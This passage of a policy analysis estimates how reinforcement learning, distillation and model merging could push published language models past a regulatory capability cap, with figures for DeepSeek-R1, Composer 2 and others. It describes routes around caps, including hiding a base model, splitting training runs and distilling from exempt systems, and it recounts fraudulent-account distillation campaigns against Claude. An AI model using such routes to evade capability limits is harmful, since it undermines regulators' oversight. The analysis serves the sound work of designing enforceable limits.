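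Compute-equivalent gain also exaggerates improvements on tests where pretraining helps little. Suppose ten times more pretraining adds 10 points on one test and 1 point on another. A 2-point improvement then has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6 on the first test and 100 on the second. This is probably why InstructGPT's figure is so large, since pretraining alone teaches models to follow instructions poorly.

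The 2023 estimates are also out of date. They compare improved models with plain ones, but developers now apply many of these methods before release, so the post-release gain is only what outsiders add beyond the developer's own post-training. For example, fine-tuning a 2026 model to use a calculator adds little, because the model can already use one.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, have since measured something closer to this. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 models and tested some 2,000 more, many of them fine-tuned versions of the same published weights. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed. This boundary follows an S-shaped curve:

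$$q(C) = y_0 + L \cdot \sigma(a + b \log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $y_0$ is the lowest score on the curve, $L$ is how far the curve can rise, and $a$ and $b$ set where and how steeply it rises. At $10^{24}$ FLOP the boundary is 54% on the hardest level of a competition maths benchmark and 83% on a test of following instructions. Models fresh from pretraining were already close to the boundary on a test of professional knowledge, but far below it on the maths and instruction tests. Post-training mostly adds skill in using knowledge the model already has.

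Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary moves by dividing the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. In maths, the boundary kept rising, so a regulator's mid-2024 estimate of the best maths performance attainable with a given amount of pretraining would soon have been too low. But part of the rise may come from newer base models trained on better data, in which case further training has improved the older published weights by less than the curve suggests.

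The boundary has two shortcomings for enforcing a cap. It leaves out the top 2% of models, and a cap fails if even one model exceeds it. It also ignores how much compute people used for post-training. A weekend of fine-tuning counts the same as a project that used more compute than the original pretraining, so a new kind of compute-intensive post-training could break the pattern without warning.

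### DeepSeek-R1 in numbers

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from V3's base, the version that had only been pretrained. It trained one of them, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. The model's average score for a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the trained model's score to 86.7%.

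R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 from the same base by alternating supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning produced a model called Dev1, and RL then produced Dev2. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek next had the model generate many solutions and kept the best for another round of SFT, which used about 800,000 samples in all. A final round of RL covered general use as well as reasoning.

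| Test | R1-Zero (RL only) | Dev1 (after first SFT) | Dev2 (after first RL) | R1 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified), % | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 49.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

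A few thousand examples took the base model from 15.6% on the AIME to Dev1's 59.0%, most of the way to R1's final score. Once somebody has good examples of reasoning, most of the gain in maths takes very little training. (Getting them from a stronger model is distillation, which has its own section.) The gains varied a lot by field. R1 ended slightly below R1-Zero in science and improved only modestly at fixing software, where DeepSeek did little RL because each attempt took too long to check.

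DeepSeek estimated in *Nature* in 2025 that R1 cost $294,000 to train, its first estimate for the model according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, and R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, or 41,000 chip-hours. Creating the data for supervised fine-tuning took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, for which DeepSeek assumes a rental price of $2 each.

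The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* objects that this figure leaves out the much larger cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* gives that cost as 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about $5.6 million, so R1 added only about 5%. The objection is fair for estimating the cost of building such a model from scratch. But a cap is harder to enforce when most of the cost is in V3, because anyone can download V3's weights for free and pay only for the further training.

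A better reason to distrust the $294,000 figure for R1 is that it covers only successful runs. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* makes the same point about V3, whose published cost leaves out staff, failed ideas and test runs. DeepSeek also tried its approach on a smaller model before training R1, and the total excludes the cost of the chips used for that. The first team to find a method has to pay for all this work, while later teams can learn the method from the paper.

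Whether the MIRI draft would have stopped R1 depends on how inspectors count compute. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, 147,000 chip-hours come to $2.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, twice the limit for post-training. But chips that generate long answers one token at a time usually run far below 40%. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers averaged 8,000 tokens, and each token took about 8 operations per active parameter to generate and train on, a direct count of operations gives $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for R1-Zero. Estimating from its chip-hours at 40% gives $1.5 \times 10^{23}$, more than ten times as much. The 8,000 is a guess, since DeepSeek reports only the maximum length, which was 32,768 tokens for most of the run and 65,536 later. Anyone writing a limit on post-training needs to specify which method applies, and the 30% margin of error that the European Commission allows looks optimistic for RL.

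### What other companies have added

DeepSeek was improving its own model. Prime Intellect, a start-up that builds open tools for AI training, did the same with somebody else's. It started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, and used SFT followed by RL to make INTELLECT-3. Z.ai had already done its own post-training on the same base, so the comparison shows what an outsider could add beyond the developer's efforts. Senghaas and colleagues report these scores, in percent:

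| Test | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.9 | 81.9 |

Prime Intellect used 512 Nvidia H200 chips over two months, including experiments. That is about 750,000 chip-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 an hour. If the chips had run at 40% of peak speed throughout, they would have performed about $10^{24}$ FLOP, though the true figure is probably much lower for the same reason as with R1. INTELLECT-3 also beat GLM-4.5, a model three times its size, in maths and programming. Senghaas and colleagues did not compare it with any closed model, so their results are little help in judging how close an outsider could get to the frontier. INTELLECT-3's scores were still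 rising when training stopped, so the gains in the table are not the most this approach could have achieved. Part of the improvement came from reasoning examples written by DeepSeek's R1 rather than from practice.

Cursor went much further with Composer 2, a programming model launched in March 2026. It took Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had published in January, continued pretraining it on code, and then ran RL in a copy of Cursor's editor with the tools that customers use. Cursor compared the result with leading closed models. Where the table has two numbers, the first comes from Cursor's own tests and the second is the score that the model's developer reports. The exception is Claude's first number on Terminal-Bench, which comes from a public leaderboard.

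| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |

On CursorBench, Composer 2 closed about 90% of the gap between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4. But Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' work and designed the training to closely match that kind of work. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored less than a point above what Moonshot AI reports for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench, it closed three quarters of the gap by Cursor's measurements and just under half by the model developers' figures. Within three months, an outside company brought a published model roughly to the frontier in one kind of work, but improved it much less on a public test of similar skills.

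Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of Composer 2's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor. If Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 is right, Cursor added about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would cost some $24 million on rented H100s. That is 170 times the MIRI draft's limit for a post-training run. It is also three times the compute used for the Kimi base, so Cursor would be the new model's provider under the European Commission's guidelines. An enforced compute limit would have stopped this project, or at least forced Cursor to split it into many pieces.

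Estimating what Cursor's training added would have required knowing which model Cursor started from. Its launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, and a developer found the connection by noticing an internal name in the software's responses. Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership and had no legal reason to hide it. A team trying to evade a cap would be more careful to hide its starting model.

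Cursor later built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same recipe and that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Digital Applied (2026) reports an estimate by the training company DataCamp that Cursor's own work made up about 85% of the total compute this time. If so, Cursor added more than five times the compute Moonshot AI had used. The estimate is second-hand and may be wrong, but the ranking alone shows that Cursor could get more out of these weights than it had with Composer 2. Within months, a test of Kimi K2.5 based on the first project would have underestimated what further training could add.

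### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. To test this, they let the model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance ($1-0.98^{100}$) of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If RL raises the 2% to 60%, the model does much better on the first try, but at a problem it could already solve.

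In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning of RL-trained models already lies within the range of what the base model produces when it answers repeatedly. The set of problems a model could solve often shrank during training, presumably because it no longer produced unusual approaches. Six popular RL methods gave similar results. Distillation, however, could add ways of reasoning that the student model didn't have.

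DeepSeek's account of R1 fits this view quite well. Guo and colleagues explain that V3 was pretrained on so much maths and code that it could already produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. R1-Zero could often solve the hardest problems in another maths benchmark from the start, and its accuracy on them rose from about 55% early in training to 90%.

The Cursor Research Team disputes that this is all RL can do. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose on CursorBench and on other tasks kept out of the training. The team concludes that RL was increasing the range of problems the model could solve. The run was much larger than most academic groups can afford, but its results don't settle the question. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in 16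 attempts rises from under 2% to 56%, even though the starting model could have solved it with a few thousand tries. To refute Yue and colleagues, Cursor would need to show problems that the trained model solves but the starting model fails even after a very large number of attempts.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to the question in Yue and colleagues' title, provided that training follows a curriculum, in which problems get harder as the model improves. This is plausible because of how RL works. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a group of 16 answers will almost never contain a success, so training on that problem directly teaches it almost nothing. But training on easier problems of the same kind might raise its chance on the hard one to 1%. About 15% of groups would then contain a success, and the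 model could start learning from them. Both Prime Intellect and Cursor adjusted problem difficulty during training, which may help explain why their scores kept rising.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A solution that a model produces once in a million attempts is within its range, but few people would say the model can solve the problem. When a model is trained on a curriculum, "making existing ability more reliable" and "creating new ability" can describe the same process.

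If Yue and colleagues are right, a regulator can estimate the most that RL could add to a model before anyone publishes its weights. Running the model many times on each test problem and counting the problems it solves at least once would give this estimate with fairly little compute. Their finding would also mean that the dangerous ability is already in the weights on the day of release. A limit on post-training compute would then do little good, because bringing out existing ability can take as little compute as it did for R1. The cap would have to apply to the model's best result in many attempts.

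Even if RL only makes a model more reliable, that can greatly raise its success rate on long tasks. On a task with 30 steps that all have to go right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 74% of the time. On long tasks such as running a research project or breaking into a network, reliability is most of what separates a model below the cap from one above it.

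If RL can create new ability, repeated sampling of the published model underestimates what further training can add, and a tester would have to do the training to measure the gain. The gain would then depend on how much compute, data and time outsiders have, so limits on post-training compute would matter much more. The safe margin below the cap would have to be wide enough for a project the size of Cursor's, unless those limits reliably prevented such projects.

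## Estimating what distillation from stronger models adds

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model happens to find. In distillation, a stronger teacher model can show the student model the solution, usually at far lower cost. Under a cap, distillation could bring published models close to the level of the best permitted systems. It is less clear whether it could take them beyond that level.

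### How a student learns from its teacher

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$, training minimises

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{v} \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

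where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$ at position $t$, after the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. The sum is zero when the two agree everywhere. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 35%, the student learns that either would do, whereas a written answer shows only one of them. The catch is that whoever trains the student has to see the teacher's probabilities, which in practice means having its weights. As the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough for this method.

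People who accuse one company of distilling another's model usually mean that it trained a student model on the teacher's written answers, using the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that works with human examples. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* treats this simpler method as a second meaning of "distillation". The method requires only an account with the teacher's developer or a transcript that somebody else saved. The most valuable part of the teacher's output is the reasoning it writes before its answer, so some developers hide that reasoning or show only a summary.

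Written answers have a weakness. They cover only situations that the teacher gets into, so a student that goes wrong at the third step has no example of how to recover. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher judge it token by token. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the student can then get guidance at exactly the point where it went wrong, though even a capable teacher can mislead it there. A common reward for each token is

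$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If the student gave its chosen token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method as reinforcement learning (RL) with the teacher in place of a checker. A 5,000-token answer gets 5,000 scores instead of one, but computing them still requires the teacher's probabilities. A developer using a closed teacher can at best ask it for an overall grade.

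Publishing a model's weights therefore also makes it a better teacher, because anyone can then use it in all these ways.

### What students have gained

The best-known early results came at the beginning of 2025, when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several small models, without RL, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME maths competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. The same base model scored only 47.0% when they trained it with RL and no teacher. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and each was used twice, fine-tuning the Qwen model took about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is well below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and would cost roughly $2,000 in chip time.

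Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *s1*, fine-tuning a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they also forced it to reason for longer. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. It cost about \$14 and used about $10^{19}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the reporting threshold.

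These gains took so little training partly because the student models had already learned a lot of maths but had never learned to reason at length. A near-ceiling model of 2026 has already learned to do that, and developers now use much more data. The RLHF Book lists a popular 2023 dataset with 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, and a 2025 dataset with 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

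*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found more limited benefits from on-policy distillation, though it tested mostly small students, including models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In one setting, the teacher solved 59.5% of problems in a single attempt and 86.9% at least once in many attempts. Distillation raised every student's single-attempt score, but never above the share of problems that the student could already solve at least once in many attempts before training. Every student also stayed below the teacher, and the smallest was furthest behind. The share of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts usually changed by ten percentage points or less.

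This seems to contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that distillation, unlike RL, could give a model new ways of reasoning. The results probably differ because their distilled model trained on a teacher's written answers, which can contain steps the student would never have tried. On-policy distillation works on the student's own attempts, so it has much the same limits as RL. *Solving Without Stopping* offers some support for this explanation. Students that had first trained on the teacher's answers widened their range a little more, by 13 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 10 for the smaller one.

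A stronger teacher isn't always a better one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers with broadly similar scores and found that the student consistently learned more from the one that reasoned more like it did. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that a wide gap between teacher and student can turn the teacher's signal into noise, and that easily imitated teachers bring quick gains that soon level off. Someone designing a cap can't rely much on these limits, because both experiments used a student with 1.7 billion parameters, and a student near the cap would be much closer in capability to any teacher it was likely to have.

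### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a congressional committee on February 12, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported new distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

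| Laboratory | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
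| SenseTime | – | No total given |

In between, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges from April 22 to June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures should not be added. Not every exchange was training data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

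All of these counts come from the accuser. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified them.

Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that Zhipu targeted the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. A US testing body later rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Anthropic also reports that in its own experiments, distillation made student models better at biology or hacking even when the exchanges hardly touched on those subjects. If that is right, a developer can't keep a dangerous skill out of student models just by having the teacher refuse questions about it.

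On October 12, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that, on early evidence, new measures had cut the data harvested by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that the amount of reasoning text extracted fell by a factor of 10 to 100. That is a large reduction from a very high level. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is still 1.5 million, more than the number of prompts in the big training set of 2025.

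Governments have done less. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes the White House's April plan as information sharing, best practices and a promise to explore ways of holding foreign firms accountable. In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid a conflict with Beijing. Uren doubts that anything short of a ban would work, because students, developers and resellers also pay for the grey market that gives Chinese users access to American models. Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models would probably have stopped distillation from those models, but only by keeping nearly everybody from using them. The government has since lifted the controls.

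In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that urges developers to detect distillation campaigns, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

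### How much of the followers' progress depends on it

For a cap, the important question about these campaigns is whether the followers would stall without a stronger model to copy.

The American agencies come close to saying that they would, calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. But they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although both came out months after the original R1 of January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. They also say that Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect that model. The dates support him, since Anthropic announced on June 30 that customers would regain access to Fable 5 and Moonshot launched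 Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot could still have collected some data before the export controls, or used Fable 5 data in the last weeks of training.

Lambert thinks distillation can help a great deal when a laboratory enters a field where it has little experience, such as advanced physics problems. In his response to Anthropic's February disclosure, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on. He argues that distillation's role is still limited because SFT on a teacher's answers is now only the start of post-training, and most of the later gains come from RL. RL needs enormous numbers of attempts by the student itself, and nobody could afford to have the strongest closed models grade them all.

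The scale has changed since he wrote that response. At the same 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The number of exchanges shows how much a company wanted the data, but it is weak evidence of how much its models improved.

Scores can't show how much distillation adds either. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were going on. Distillation may have kept the gap from growing faster or made little difference. The Brookings Institution, cited in the law and policy journal Just Security, suggests that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get near the frontier with far less computing power.

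Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation as a shortcut would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for big technology companies with their own data. Anthropic's new defences may test this prediction. The short lag that Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December fits it, but Moonshot could have trained that model on data it already had.

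Some critics object to the accusations. Computer Weekly notes that many people accuse the same American companies of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fraud and the breach of its terms. Whether the teacher model's owner consented makes no difference to a capability cap.

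It would be unwise to count on the followers stalling. They clearly find distillation useful, but several also have strong reinforcement learning of their own, which requires a way to check outputs but not a stronger model to learn from.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

If no model exceeds the cap, the simplest expectation is that distillation can bring other models up to the cap but not past it. The students in *Solving Without Stopping* and those distilled from R1 all ended below their teachers, which fits this expectation. But they were much smaller than their teachers, and someone trying to break a cap would choose a student as large as the teacher.

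The few apparent counterexamples also involve other training. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks much of this came from internal distillation from versions of Opus. He describes such cases as unlikely and dependent on release dates. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3, which learned partly from examples of R1's reasoning, scored higher than the original R1 on the 2024 AIME. But after learning from those examples, it also went through its own RL, and the examples may have come from a later version of R1. These cases suggest that a student can end up better than its teacher, but they don't show that imitation alone can achieve this.

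Training only on a teacher's best answers is a clearer way past it. The teacher in *Solving Without Stopping* succeeded in 59.5% of single attempts but solved 86.9% of the problems at least once. With a reliable checker, a developer could collect a correct solution to each problem the teacher solved and train only on those. A student that learned all of them would beat the teacher's single-attempt score by 27 points. That is an upper bound on these problems, and nobody has shown that a student can reach it. DeepSeek did something similar when it kept only the best of its model's solutions for R1's second round of fine-tuning. The method also works without a stronger teacher, since a model can learn from its own selected answers. This is another reason to apply a cap to the best of many attempts.

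The teacher can also be a copy of the student. In on-policy self-distillation, the copy sees a solution or feedback that the student doesn't, and the student learns to answer as the copy does. The supply of solutions limits this method. Human solutions to known problems may not take a model far beyond human ability, but solutions that a program can verify might.

A student model distilled from several specialist models might break a cap that none of them breaks. The Sanders–Casar bill defines superintelligence by performance across a broad range of tasks. Models that each match experts in only one field, such as chemistry, law or programming, would be legal, but a student that learned from all of them might not be. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes this kind of training for fields such as maths and programming. The combined model performed only slightly worse than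 each specialist in that specialist's field, and further RL closed most of the gap. Lambert expects post-training to depend increasingly on distillation from several teachers. This is a serious problem for any cap on general ability, because a regulator who tests each specialist separately would find nothing wrong.

The most straightforward danger is a teacher above the cap, which could be a system that a government exempts for alignment research or one that a company runs secretly. In DeepSeek's 2025 experiment, distillation closed 78% of the gap between what RL alone achieved and the teacher's score for the 32-billion-parameter student. If a teacher were well above the cap, a student could fall just as far short of it and still exceed the cap, while using too little compute to trigger a compute limit. An exempted system's answers would therefore need nearly as much protection as its weights.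 This may be feasible for a system with few users. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, though it could have missed some. This protection would come too late if the cap were set below existing models, because people have already kept millions of those models' answers.

Even if the leading developers comply fully, distillation from closed models at the cap can raise published models above the release limit. Suppose the cap is 160 on Epoch AI's index and the release limit is 150. If distillation closed 78% of that gap, as it did on DeepSeek's maths test, a published model at the limit would rise to about 158. Other methods would then have to add only about 2 points to break the cap, instead of 10. Defences like Anthropic's could preserve more of the margin while every model at the cap stays closed, but they would be useless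 once a developer published the weights of one.

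## Estimating what merging and scaffolding add

In the last example, distillation left a published model about 2 points short of the cap on Epoch AI's index. Merging or scaffolding might close that gap without another training run. Neither uses enough chips for an inspector to notice, so a regulator has to estimate their effect in advance.

### How merging works

The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, the new set is $\lambda\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\theta_2$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Task arithmetic is more flexible because it works with the changes that fine-tuning made. Let $W_0$ be the published base weights and $W_i$ the weights after team $i$ has fine-tuned them. Then

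$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,(W_i - W_0),$$

where $\alpha_i$ sets how much of team $i$'s change goes in and $\lambda$ scales the total. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, and a maths team has moved it to 0.56 and a programming team to 0.53. Adding both changes in full gives 0.59. If the programming team had moved it to 0.45 instead, the merged weight would be 0.51, and most of the maths team's change would be gone.

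Models usually need a common ancestor to be merged. A network's internal units have no natural order, so two networks trained separately may do similar work at different positions, and averaging them position by position mixes unrelated units. Fine-tunes of one published model mostly keep its arrangement. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, mention methods for lining up the units of unrelated models first, but the results below all come from models with a shared base. Outsiders therefore can't simply average Kimi K3 with GLM-5.3. But once a developer publishes a near-ceiling model, anyone can merge any of its fine-tunes with any other. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) points out that the merged model takes no more memory or time to run than one of the models merged into it.

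Combining fine-tuned models can greatly reduce accuracy when their changes conflict. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) took eight image-recognition models fine-tuned from one base, each for a different task. One of them read house numbers correctly 97.6% of the time. When they added the other seven models' changes at full strength, its accuracy fell to 41.0%. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't account for how a change affects other tasks, so they briefly retrained each of the seven to behave like the base model on inputs from outside its own task. Adding these adjusted changes lowered the house-number model's accuracy by only 2.7 points. On language models, the technique beat the best other methods they tested by up to 2.9%. It needs sample inputs but not their correct answers, so a third party could apply it to other people's published fine-tunes.

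### Merged models against their best ingredient

Merging matters to a cap only if the merged model can do something that none of its source models could. Hitit and colleagues tested this in conditions much like those of the ten teams that each modify one published model without coordinating. For each of four open base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they collected 12 public fine-tunes made for various purposes. They merged random selections of these using six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest method, reliably beat both the base model and every individual fine-tune, and its average gain was generally below 1%. The more elaborate methods, which try to remove conflicts between changes, mostly ended up close to the base model.

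Choosing which models to merge helps. *Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta for benchmarks already divided into categories. The method looks for categories in which a model's score is a poor predictor of its score in the others, picks the best model for each, and tries mixtures of those models, varying their weights in steps of 10%. On a test of calling software tools, a 50:30:20 mixture of three 70-billion-parameter models scored 80.7%, compared with 78.6% for the best single model.

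These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the benchmarks had no separate validation questions and Maiti and colleagues chose both the models and the proportions by their test scores. An equal mixture of the selected 70-billion-parameter models scored 78.4%, just under the best of those models alone, so the whole gain from merging them came from tuning the proportions. But three models allow only 36 mixtures in steps of 10%, which limits overfitting, and the merged models did not get significantly worse on unrelated benchmarks.

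In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged one Japanese model and two English maths models, all fine-tuned from the same 7-billion-parameter base. Over 1,000 trials, an evolutionary algorithm proposed settings for the merge, measured how many of 1,069 Japanese maths problems the resulting model solved, and varied the most successful settings. On 250 separate problems, the three original models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, while the merged model scored 52.0%. Akiba and colleagues then stacked layers from the merged model and the Japanese one to make a larger model, which scored 55.2%.

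| Source | Models and test | Best ingredient, % | Merged model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akiba and colleagues | Three 7B models, Japanese maths | 30.0 | 52.0 (55.2 with stacked layers) |
| Akiba and colleagues | Two 13B models, Japanese maths | 13.2 | 31.2 (34.0 with stacked layers) |
| Maiti and colleagues | 8B models, calling tools | 72.4 | 76.5 |
| Maiti and colleagues | 70B models, calling tools | 78.6 | 80.7 |
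| Maiti and colleagues | 7B models, maths in several languages | 50.9 | 51.7 |
| Maiti and colleagues | 70B models, long documents | 27.4 | 28.0 |

The jump in Japanese maths scores came mostly from recombining abilities the models already had. The problems are translations from an English benchmark on which one of the maths models scored 83.2%. The test also counts an answer as wrong unless the reasoning is in Japanese, and Akiba and colleagues found cases where an English maths model solved the problem but was marked wrong because it wrote in English. Even the best merged model scored far below what that maths model achieved in English.

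Recombining specialists can still produce a model that exceeds a cap on general ability, because many tasks need two skills at once. Suppose a task requires chemistry and programming, and each of two specialists has a 90% chance of getting its own half right and a 10% chance with the other half. Each completes the task 9% of the time. A merged model with an 80% chance at each half is worse than each specialist in its own field, but completes the task 64% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the Japanese maths result follows the same pattern. Distillation from several specialists can do the same, but unlike merging, it requires a training run.

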